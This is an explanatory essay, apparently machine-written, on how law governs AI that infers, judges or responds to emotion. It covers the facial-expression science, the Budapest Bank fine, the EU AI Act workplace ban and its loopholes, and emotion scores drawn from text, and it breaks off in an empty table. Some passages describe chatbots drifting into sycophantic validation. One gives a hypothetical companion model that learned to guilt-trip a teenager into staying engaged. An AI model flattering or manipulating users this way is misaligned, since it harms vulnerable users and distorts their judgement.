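# Governing AI systems that judge or respond to human emotion

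## What it means for a machine to judge or respond to emotion

Emotional AI is software that detects, interprets or influences what people feel. The field took its older name, affective computing, from a 1997 book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) reports that emotional AI is now used in call centres, cars, social-media analytics and chatbots for education and health care. No single law covers all these uses. A regulator or court may treat a product as surveillance, a medical device, a use of personal data or a defective consumer good, often depending on what the software does with a feeling.

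### Inferring, judging, responding

A worker might be angry at a manager for cancelling a week of leave the manager had already approved. Software can do three things with that anger.

The first is emotion inference, in which a system estimates what a person feels from their face, voice, body, text or behaviour. For example, a camera system might return "anger, 0.87", which may be wrong.

Emotion judgement is an assessment of whether a feeling, or the way someone shows it, is fitting, excessive, healthy or acceptable. "You're overreacting" is a judgement, and so is "you have every right to be furious", though people notice the second less because approval rarely feels like an assessment.

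A system's response to an emotion may change that emotion. If a worker is angry with a manager and a chatbot suggests waiting until the next day to email, the anger will probably cool, but it will probably grow if the chatbot helps the worker list every other slight of the past year.

One product can do all of this in two sentences. Suppose the worker types out the story and the chatbot replies, "You sound furious, and honestly anyone would be. Shall we write something that shows him he can't treat you like this?" The reply contains an inference, a judgement and an invitation to escalate. The chatbot can produce it without the company behind it ever storing the word "anger".

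*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts systems into those that detect emotion, those that elicit it and those that interact with a user over time. It includes judgement under interaction, as validation and sycophancy. Treating judgement as a separate category is useful in law, because a rule that applies only when a system reads an emotion can miss a system that mainly judges one.

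### How the systems work

To build a face classifier, annotators label thousands of images with emotions, and developers train a neural network to reproduce the labels. Some systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which describes a face as a set of "action units", each roughly one visible muscle movement. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow; units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together make the textbook angry face. These systems detect the units and then look up the corresponding emotion.

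Even detecting facial movements has been unreliable outside the laboratory. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automated coding matched human experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-on, posed faces. When a 2017 competition tested 38 algorithms on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%, and a stricter score combining missed movements and false alarms was below .65 out of 1. The software has surely improved since then, but these figures cover only whether a brow moved, which is easier to judge than emotion.

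Voice classifiers are built the same way. For *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained theirs on part of a collection of 151,654 snippets of podcast speech that listeners had rated for activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). The network therefore learns to predict listeners' ratings, and listeners disagree. Inoshita separates disagreement that shrinks as a developer hires more annotators from disagreement that remains however many are hired. On this account, "anger, 0.87" is a confident prediction about a label and doesn't establish what the worker feels.

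Language models don't need emotion labels. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* describes how developers first train them on enormous amounts of text and then adjust them to fit human preferences. That text includes millions of accounts of people being angry and why. An operator can ask such a model to label the emotion in a message or let it reply directly, in which case the inference is only implicit in the wording of the reply.

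A chatbot acquires its manner in the second stage. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Operators then add written instructions, such as an order to be warm and supportive. No one in this process has to decide when anger at a manager is justified, but if raters prefer replies that take the user's side, the chatbot drifts towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user beyond what the facts support. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) also notes that tuning for human preference encourages agreeable and overconfident replies.

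Models that respond in this manner also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, which averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. In such tests, the test-taker reads about a situation and says what the person in it feels or what they should do. A high score shows that a model's answers match the key, but not whether the model would give the same answers to an upset user who plainly wants different ones.

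### The dispute over reading emotion from outward signs

The idea that each basic emotion has its own facial expression owes most to the psychologist Paul Ekman, and many companies built products on it. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They point out that emotion-reading software relies on reverse inference, such as inferring anger from a scowl. That inference is sound only if people usually scowl when angry (reliability) and seldom scowl otherwise (specificity), if both patterns hold across situations and cultures (generalisability), and if the people studied really are in the emotional state the researchers assume (validity). For reliability and specificity, the reviewers treated rates of 70–90% as strong support, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak.

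The reviewers' main figures come from a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols that pooled 76 studies and 4,487 people. Researchers in these studies provoked an emotion, usually with a film clip or a staged event, and measured the face. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35% for any emotion category. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was .31. Both results are weak by the reviewers' standard, though on the whole better than chance. Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

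A system that detects every scowl and labels each one anger could still be wrong most of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera observes 2,000 moments in an office and the staff are angry in 100 of them. At a scowling rate of 25%, the angry moments produce 25 scowls. If people also scowl in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, that adds 95. The system would be right about 25 of the 120 scowls, or roughly one in five. Nobody can replace the invented 5% with a solid figure, because most published studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion.

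The review also explains why the older evidence looked much stronger. Many experiments showed people posed photographs and had them choose from a short list of emotion words, which raises agreement. Given other options, people described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". The review advises technology companies that their products detect facial movements, and that it is premature to infer what anyone feels from those movements.

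Researchers in the basic-emotion tradition replied in the same issue of the journal. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) argues that the review tested the wrong model, because six emotions with six fixed faces capture only a fraction of how people respond. According to the paper, there are dozens of distinguishable emotions, which blend together and show in posture and voice as well as the face. A failure of the six-face model therefore leaves open how much expression reveals. The objection is fair, but it concedes a good deal, since neither side defends the idea that a scowl can simply be read as anger.

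The critics' later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos and asked viewers what they had felt. Facial movement predicted 12 distinct kinds of feeling. When averaged over everyone who watched a clip, predicted and reported feelings correlated at .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. Participants were also told to "use your face expressively", whereas people tend to restrain their expressions in front of a manager. The paper lists Cowen's affiliation as Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-aware software. The number of emotions is also disputed. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* relays an objection from Barrett's side that the statistical method in Cowen's earlier work with the same videos favours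 the categories the researchers began with.

A film studio testing a trailer needs the average response across viewers, but an employer who wants to know whether a particular worker is angry needs a reading of that individual. Even the more optimistic research offers only weak support for individual readings.

Newer AI models take in face, voice and words together, so they can use some of the context that Barrett and colleagues found missing. They are better than the old lookup systems in some respects but erratic in others. *From Surface to Depth* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on video clips and also scored how closely each model's explanation of why the emotion arose matched one that people had checked.

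| Model | Correct emotion | Match on reasons (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 52% | 48 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 59% | 36 |
| Li and colleagues' own small model | 71% | 71 |

Among the three commercial models, those that were better at naming the emotion gave worse reasons for their answers. The two OpenAI models worked without sound, the small model had trained on the same kind of data, and both OpenAI and Google now have stronger models. The ranking of the models will therefore not last, though the gap between naming an emotion and explaining it may last longer.

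AI models have particular trouble recognizing anger. In early 2025, Piterman and colleagues showed silent gestures to three Gemini models. The best model scored 71% overall and 59% on negative emotions, while people scored 77% on both. Two of the three models mistook angry gestures for disgust in 45% to 92% of trials.

All these tests compare a model's output with somebody's label. El-Tawil and colleagues compared models with the speaker's own report. On one set of recorded monologues, their voice model's activation scores agreed fairly well with listeners' ratings (.48, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (.03). Agreement with speakers on valence was higher, at around .3. When speakers talked about something that mattered to them, agreement on valence rose to between .6 and .8, and models that used the words did better than the one that used the voice.

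Our worker is thus close to the best case for a machine, because they are describing their own grievance in words. Valence only indicates that the feeling is bad, which is also true of fear and grief, but the words will usually make clear which feeling it is. This is awkward for regulators, because the EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but leaves out typed text, where inferences may well be more accurate.

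### Wrong inferences, and right ones put to bad use

When a system infers the wrong emotion, the error itself causes the harm. If a camera system mistakes a worker's squint at a spreadsheet for hostility and flags it on the manager's dashboard, the worker could lose a promotion over a feeling they never had. Such errors may affect some groups more than others. Ifländer and colleagues collect evidence that systems attribute certain emotions to certain social groups, and argue that people who expect to be misread start to control which emotions they show.

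Acting on an inference about someone's emotions can harm them even when the inference is accurate. An employer might learn which staff are angry in the week before a union vote. A companion app might detect that a user is furious and lonely at midnight and offer a paid upgrade at that moment. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system that mirrors a user's emotional state can exploit vulnerability in this way whether or not anyone intended it.

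Accuracy tests and a right to contest the result help workers whose emotions the system misreads. These remedies do nothing for workers it reads correctly, who become easier to exploit as accuracy improves. Only limits on who may infer emotions, or on what they may do with the inference, help those workers.

### Feeling rules

Some influence involves neither a mistake nor an exploiter, and describing it requires the sociological concept of "feeling rules". Arlie Russell Hochschild coined the term for the shared, mostly unwritten standards for what people ought to feel, such as sadness at a funeral, happiness at a wedding or gratitude for a present. People notice these rules when they fall short of them, as when a mourner feels only relief and is ashamed of it. They then try to change what they feel as well as what they show.

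In *The Managed Heart* (1983), Hochschild studied workplaces that had taken over the management of their employees' feelings. Airline trainers taught flight attendants to get rid of their anger at rude passengers by imagining a reason for the rudeness, such as a fear of flying or a recent death in the family. The airline, which had a commercial interest in the matter, was setting a rule about whether the anger was warranted.

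From here on, "emotional norm" means a shared standard for what one should feel or show in a situation. These norms differ from place to place. Chavan and colleagues contrast Japan, where people generally discourage open anger, with Germany, where blunt speech on sensitive matters is more common. A colleague in one office might tell the worker with the cancelled leave to "let it go", while a colleague in another might say "tell him", and neither would be factually wrong.

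A chatbot that gives this kind of advice may also engage in emotional norm-setting, which means changing what users regard as a reasonable emotional response through repeated approval, correction or advice, whether or not anyone intends it. Telling a user once that "anyone would be furious" is unlikely to matter. But if a chatbot gave the same verdict on every grievance, for months, to millions of people who might otherwise have asked friends with differing views, it could shift how much anger those people consider reasonable. Experiments have begun to measure whether this happens. Ifländer and colleagues fear that a person changed in this way would not notice, because the new reactions would feel like the person's own. Norm-setting is not bad in itself. Parents do it, and a good therapist may do it on purpose, though a therapist is accountable to a licensing board.

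Five kinds of law now reach software that infers, judges or responds to emotion:

- **The EU AI Act** bans most emotion inference from biometric data in workplaces and schools.
- **Medical-device law** covers digital therapeutics, meaning software that its maker intends to treat, manage or prevent a medical condition.
- **Data protection law** limits what companies may do with the personal information that users reveal.
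- **Product liability and consumer law** let users or their families sue over defective design, missing warnings or deceptive claims.
- **Companion-chatbot laws** in China, California and New York set duties for chatbots that offer a continuing social or emotional relationship.

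## The European Union's ban on reading emotions at work and school

From May 2018 to September 2021, Budapest Bank used software to estimate how people felt when they phoned its customer service line. The bank recorded every call, and each night the software analysed the new recordings for keywords, silences, overlapping speech, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and bank employees chose customers from the list to call back. The bank kept the scores with the recordings for 45 days.

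The bank also analysed its own call handlers. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of their work. The bank could therefore use the same recording to decide to phone a customer and to give an employee a worse appraisal.

The Hungarian data protection authority, the NAIH, found the practice while working on another matter and opened an investigation in 2021. On 8 February 2022 it decided that the bank had seriously breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, over a long period. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, hosts the official summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

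Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Budapest Bank relied on its "legitimate interest" in keeping customers and working efficiently. This basis requires a company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, and the authority found that the bank had not done so properly. The bank had lumped separate purposes together and played down the risks. It rated the processing as high-risk in its own impact assessment but offered no workable remedy. The quality of the software also counted against the bank. According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), the authority considered the software poor at predicting customers' emotions, and it is hard to defend an intrusion as proportionate when the tool works badly.

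The bank did not tell customers that it analysed their voices. Its privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention, and the bank said that describing the voice analysis would have made the introduction to each call too long. Callers who found out could not have objected, because the system could not exclude anyone. The authority wanted the call handlers' interests weighed separately, since employees are subordinate to the bank and less able to refuse.

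The NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), which CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) still lists as the country's highest GDPR fine. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to make the rest of the processing comply with the GDPR. It also told the bank to analyse only as much staff data as its purpose required, and to inform staff. Lewis Silkin adds that the authority treated the ranking as automated decision-making even though a person chose whom to call. The EDPB summary does not list the GDPR's article on solely automated decisions among the breaches, so the case only weakly supports that reading.

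The authority did not hold that analysing calls with AI is unlawful in itself. CMS reads the decision as a hint that only informed and freely given consent would suffice, while DLA Piper reports the authority's view that the benefits of assessing people's emotions outweigh the harm only in rare cases, such as treating patients. A bank with better paperwork and an accurate recorded message might still have tried to justify the practice. To stop Budapest Bank, the authority had to reject its justifications one by one, after the bank had scored calls nightly for more than three years. For employers and schools, the EU has since replaced that kind of review with a prohibition.

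### The conditions of the ban

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 5 lists the practices that the Act prohibits, including the use of AI to infer emotions at work and in education (Article 5(1)(f)). This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 did not include it, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

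Two days after that date, the Commission published its interpretation, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but for now companies and regulators consult them first.

Four conditions must hold together before the ban applies:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
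2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The system does not serve a medical or safety purpose.

The ban applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them. An employer that uses a banned tool therefore breaks the law, as does the company that sold it.

The second condition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, although Article 5(1)(f) does not mention such data. The limit comes from Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission applies that definition to the ban for consistency. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of a worker's typing, but not software that infers it from the words typed. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State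 Inference*, objects to rules of this kind because either method can give an employer the same label for the same person.

The AI Act defines biometric data broadly, covering faces, voices, gait, gestures, eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals, provided that technical processing turns them into data about a person. Under the GDPR, such data counts as biometric only if it can confirm who someone is. In Budapest Bank, for example, the Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The AI Act's definition leaves out the identification requirement, which matters because most emotion software doesn't need to identify anyone. However, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that under Recital 14 of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court decided that this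 brought in the stricter test, much of the software that the ban seems to cover would escape it.

Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles and guide its interpretation. Recital 18 lists examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting obvious expressions and gestures, unless the detection is used to infer an emotion. According to the Commission, software that detects a smile does not recognise emotion unless it concludes that the person is happy. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera.

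Barrett and colleagues urged technology companies to make the same distinction, but it is less clear in a workplace. Suppose a supermarket's cameras count each cashier's smiles, and the manager takes a low count to mean that a cashier is unhappy. The software has detected only movements, and the manager has inferred the emotion. The supermarket could say that its system infers nothing, though under Recital 18 it also matters what the detected expressions are used for. Renaming the output is less likely to work, because the Commission counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

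The workplace and education conditions also reach a long way. A workplace can be a warehouse, a car or a video call, and the people in it can be contractors, trainees, volunteers or job applicants. Education includes vocational and continuing training, online courses and admissions. Many of the Commission's examples pair two uses of nearly the same technology:

| Use | Treatment under Article 5(1)(f) |
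|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its staff's anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its callers' anger by voice | Outside the ban |
| A call centre uses emotion recognition only to train staff, and the results cannot affect their jobs | Outside the ban |
| A supermarket's cameras track whether staff are happy | Banned |
| A supermarket's cameras look for a customer about to commit a robbery | Outside the ban, if no employee is tracked and safeguards are sufficient |
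| An employer reads the emotions of applicants or staff on probation | Banned |
| A college tracks where students look during an online exam | Outside the ban, unless the software also detects anxiety or arousal |
| A language-learning app reads a learner's emotions | Outside the ban, unless a school requires students to use it |
| A system warns a pilot or driver who seems tired | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |

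National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can enforce the ban on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. €35 million is more than fifty times what Budapest Bank paid. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the Budapest Bank case as a precedent, though the Hungarian authority decided it three years before the ban applied.

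### Burnout, meetings and resignations

The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the guidelines. General monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify, so an employer could not rely on the exception to analyse employees' voices for early signs of burnout. Therapeutic use qualifies only if the system is a medical device carrying the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The safety exception protects life and health, so an employer can't invoke it to prevent fraud or guard property. Under either exception, the employer must show an explicit need, limit the use to what is strictly necessary, and use the data for nothing else.

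The employer could argue instead that burnout is exhaustion, a physical state outside the definition. That argument might work for a system that detects only signs of drowsiness, but it would be less convincing for one that analyzes speech in weekly meetings and reports that someone has grown bitter about the job. Many products will fall between these two cases, because a tired face can look like a sad one and the Act does not specify whether a lasting low mood counts as an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum expects such cases to need detailed analysis of the circumstances, well beyond the biometric data.

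A company may buy a tool to transcribe its video calls and find that the tool also scores the mood of the people on them. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers emotion inference as a secondary function. The ban probably does apply to an employer that switches on the mood score, because the employer is then using AI to infer emotions, whatever else the software does. The Commission says the ban covers systems that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams from voice and video, even when the aim is to prevent conflict.

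The vendor's position is less clear. In the article, the words "for this specific purpose" qualify putting a system into service, so a vendor could say its purpose was transcription. But a footnote in the guidelines suggests that the capability to infer emotions may be enough when a company places a system on the market. Taken literally, the footnote would worry the makers of general AI models, because many of these models will name the emotion in a video clip if asked. A regulator would still have to connect the model to a workplace or school.

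The ban is also harder to apply to calls with customers, because it covers the employee's voice but not the customer's. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) takes sentiment analysis of a sales team's calls as a case study. The employer would have to separate the speakers in each recording and analyse only the customer's voice. The Commission addresses this only briefly, in its example about suspicious customers.

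The AI Act would likewise treat the two uses of emotion recognition in the Budapest Bank case differently. It would ban the bank from scoring its call handlers by the emotion in their voices, but not from ranking callers by the anger in their voices. The bank would still have to answer for the ranking under the GDPR, as it did in 2022.

Some employers care more about whether workers plan to leave than whether they are angry, and it is disputed whether the ban covers systems that infer such intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the hypothetical example of a system that predicts resignations from facial expressions in meetings. The Commission reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. The law firm Freshfields takes this reading as confirmation, and the Dutch data protection authority shares it. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts it, and the wording supports the Forum, since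 the definition in Article 3(39) covers "emotions or intentions" while the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the Article 5 prohibitions because these carry the Act's highest fines.

The practical argument against the narrow reading is that it would bar an employer from using software to judge whether a worker's face shows unhappiness, but not whether the same face shows a plan to resign. A vendor could avoid the ban just by renaming the output. National authorities will probably follow the Commission until a court rules otherwise, so an employer relying on the narrow reading would be taking a considerable risk.

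### What remains lawful, and when the duties begin

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet certain duties. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers clear information, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

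These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus left the ban on reading emotions at work and school in place. It also added to the list of prohibited practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

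The Omnibus also left in place Article 50(3), which requires deployers to tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating, except where the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that deployers must tell people how the system operates but that this article doesn't require them to say why it is there. The GDPR may separately require them to give the reason.

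| Rule on emotion recognition | Where it applies | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, Article 5(1)(f) | Work and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice, Article 50(3) | Permitted uses, with an exception for crime | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | Permitted uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, systems in regulated products | Permitted uses | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a shop that reads emotions from its customers' faces must put up a suitable notice and comply with the GDPR, and the AI Act requires little else. If these rules had existed in 2018, they would have required Budapest Bank to tell its callers about its software, but they would not have addressed the software's quality.

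The high-risk duties will address quality, but companies do not yet have a settled way to prove that they meet them. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried self-certification on a facial emotion system from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotion detected in the viewer's face through a webcam. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt its neural network and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is similar to a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

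The researchers examined two of the six areas, reliability and fairness. The first version failed, partly because its data contained too little information about race and age to check whether it worked equally well across groups. They found better data, retrained the model and assessed it again. The new version was more accurate, estimated its own uncertainty more reliably, and met the catalogue's criteria in both areas. Testing also exposed faults that a review of the documents alone could have missed.

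Even so, the researchers do not regard the result as legal compliance. A company is presumed to comply if it follows harmonised European standards, which translate the Act's general duties into technical requirements. The standards bodies had not finished these standards, which was one reason for wanting a delay. In May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on which systems count as high-risk, through its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

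The study still measured accuracy by agreement with human labels, not with what the people in the pictures felt. The standards will have to specify whether the accuracy duty requires more than that.

A companion chatbot that detects sadness in its user's voice and replies more gently is an emotion recognition system, because it infers an emotion from biometric data. The ban does not apply to someone using it at home, but the company running it must already notify the user and will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. If an employer gave the same chatbot to its staff as a wellbeing coach, the ban would apply unless the product qualified for the medical exception.

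The analysis is less certain if the companion runs on a model that converts speech directly to speech. Such a model may soften its reply to a shaky voice without ever generating the label "sad". The company could argue that it built a conversational product whose purpose was never to identify emotions, and Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition systems by their purpose. A regulator could reply that marketing the product as sensitive to mood shows that this is its purpose. These duties no longer apply if the user types instead of speaking, because there is then no biometric data, even if the companion responds in exactly the same way.

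### Manipulation and vulnerability

Two other prohibitions apply to any AI system, whatever data it uses and wherever people use it. They concern how a system affects a person's behaviour, so they can cover a text-based companion.

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably weakening the person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) instead covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

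The Commission's reading of "purposefully manipulative" techniques can include those a system learns from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. This matters for chatbots, because the usual training method rewards replies that people like. However, the Commission would not treat a technique as purposeful if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce likely harm.

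Article 50(1) generally requires that users be told they are talking to a machine. This reduces the risk of deception but does not rule out manipulation, which Recital 29 describes as including cases where people notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. Many people who grow attached to an AI companion know that it is software.

In a hypothetical case, an app's model has learned that users stay longer if it sounds hurt when they leave. A 15-year-old starts staying up most of the night with the app, stops going to school and becomes seriously depressed. A regulator would have a plausible case under both provisions. The learned guilt-tripping is a manipulative technique even if no engineer asked for it, the user's age is a listed vulnerability, and skipping school is a decision the user might not otherwise have made. Recital 29 includes psychological harm and harm that builds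 up over time. The regulator would still need a plausible causal link from the technique to the depression, and the company would point to other possible causes in the teenager's life.

The case is weaker for a lonely man of 40 who stops seeing his friends. Article 5(1)(b) does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. He could argue that it is a social situation, but the examples in Recital 29 are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, which suggests that the legislators had disadvantage in mind. A regulator could instead use Article 5(1)(a), which does not require a vulnerability, but it would have to show that losing touch with friends amounts to significant harm. Under the guidelines, neither prohibition covers manipulation that is unlikely to cause such harm, so an app that merely urges him to keep chatting, or wastes an hour of his evening, is lawful under Article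 5.

Emotional norm-setting is even further from meeting the threshold. A chatbot that regularly tells people their anger is justified may use no deceptive technique, and it may be impossible to identify a decision that its advice distorted. Article 5(1)(a) does count harm to groups, so one could argue that small changes across millions of users add up. But that argument would need evidence that people's decisions changed as well as their feelings, and the call for a narrow reading would weigh against it.

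### Doubtful science or unequal power

The legislators gave two reasons for the ban in Recital 44. First, they had serious concerns about whether AI can identify emotions at all, and named limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings. These correspond to three of the tests that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions in a review that the Commission's guidelines cite in a footnote. Second, they were concerned about the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students.

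Critics find the ban inconsistent because software that cannot tell whether a cashier is angry cannot tell whether a customer is angry either, yet the Act permits its use on customers. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports a similar objection from an anonymous writer who claimed to be an EU civil servant. Shortly before the Act's adoption, the writer objected that it left police and migration authorities free to use emotion recognition, and pointed to iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that developed an AI lie detector for borders. Two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had also wanted a broader ban. Their joint opinion on the draft Act called inferring emotions "highly undesirable" and said the law should prohibit it, except for certain uses in health or research.

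The reply is that the ban is justified mainly by the unequal power between employer and worker. A shopper who dislikes the cameras can go to another shop, but a cashier may have to find another job. On this view, the weak science makes matters worse because the cashier has little chance of contesting a false reading. An accurate system would be objectionable too, since it would give the employer even more power. The Hungarian authority reasoned similarly when it asked for separate treatment of the bank's employees, and the Future of Privacy Forum sees the ban as continuing that reasoning.

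Unequal power is a good explanation for why the ban covers workplaces and schools. It also explains why there would still be a case for the ban if the software improved, which the scientific objection alone cannot do. But it does not explain why the ban does not extend further. A traveller questioned at a border or a suspect in a police interview has less freedom to walk away than most employees, and a wrong reading could harm them more than a poor appraisal would harm an employee. If unequal power is the reason for the ban, these are among the strongest cases for one, yet the Act classes them as high-risk, with duties that do not begin until December 2027.

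Whether customers need the same protection is harder to decide. Most can leave, although someone disputing a debt with their only bank can't do so easily. The GDPR still protects customers, and it was enough to stop Budapest Bank, but that was because the bank had hidden the analysis and neglected its assessments. A company that asks for consent, keeps good records and uses better software would be much harder to stop.

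## Emotion scores drawn from text

Suppose an employer asks every job applicant the same five questions, and software turns the answers into a label. The software labels one applicant "emotionally unstable", and the employer rejects them. In one version, the applicant speaks the answers and the software analyses the sound of their voice; in the other, the applicant types the answers and the software analyses the words. The label, the software's accuracy and the employer's decision are the same in both. This example adapts Horiuchi's comparison of brain signals with written text.

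The EU AI Act probably prohibits an employer from rejecting a job applicant because of an emotion score drawn from their voice, but probably permits it if the score is drawn from their writing, even though the applicant loses the same job for the same reason.

A vendor could contest even the voice version by arguing that emotional instability is a lasting tendency and therefore a personality trait. The European Commission wants "emotions" read broadly, which helps the applicant. The vendor has little defence if the software detects distress or anger in the voice and converts those readings into the label. It has a better defence if the software scores personality directly from pitch and pauses.

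### Whether the ban covers written words

Emotion scores drawn from text fall outside the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act only because the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only biometric data. The article itself does not contain that limit.

A lawyer for the rejected applicant could attack this reading. The legislators used the defined term "emotion recognition system" for the duty to notify people but not for the ban, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. The imbalance of power behind the ban is just as great when the system analyses an applicant's writing. The Commission's own example of text outside the ban is also rather narrow, since it describes software that infers emotions from text to define the style or tone of an article, not to judge the person who wrote it.

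The Commission's reading keeps the Act consistent. Without the biometric limit, the Act would prohibit inferring emotions from text in an office but would not treat it as emotion recognition in a shop. The ban would also cover ordinary behaviour. If a manager asked a chatbot to summarise an employee's email and learned that "she's frustrated about the rota", the manager would have used AI to infer a worker's emotion, and the employer would face the highest fines in the Act. A court that wanted to avoid this result would probably side with the Commission.

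Typing can produce biometric data. A web form can record how long an applicant holds down each key and how long they wait before pressing the next. These patterns, known as keystroke dynamics, differ between people, and the Commission lists them with gait and voice as behavioural biometrics. The ban would therefore cover an emotion label based on halting typing, but a vendor whose product also analysed the words could remove the timing data and keep selling the label.

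An employer could similarly get around the ban by recording a spoken interview, converting it to text and scoring only the transcript. This is probably lawful on the Commission's logic, because the inference uses the words. A regulator could reply that the transcript comes from technical processing of a voice, but by that argument almost any transcript would be biometric data.

### Other rules that reach the written version

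The AI Act also lists recruitment and the evaluation of workers as high-risk uses, whatever data the system uses. The vendor of the written version must therefore meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. Until then, the Act gives little protection to applicants rejected because of their written answers.

| Source of the label | Ban on inferring emotions at work | High-risk duties for recruitment |
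|---|---|---|
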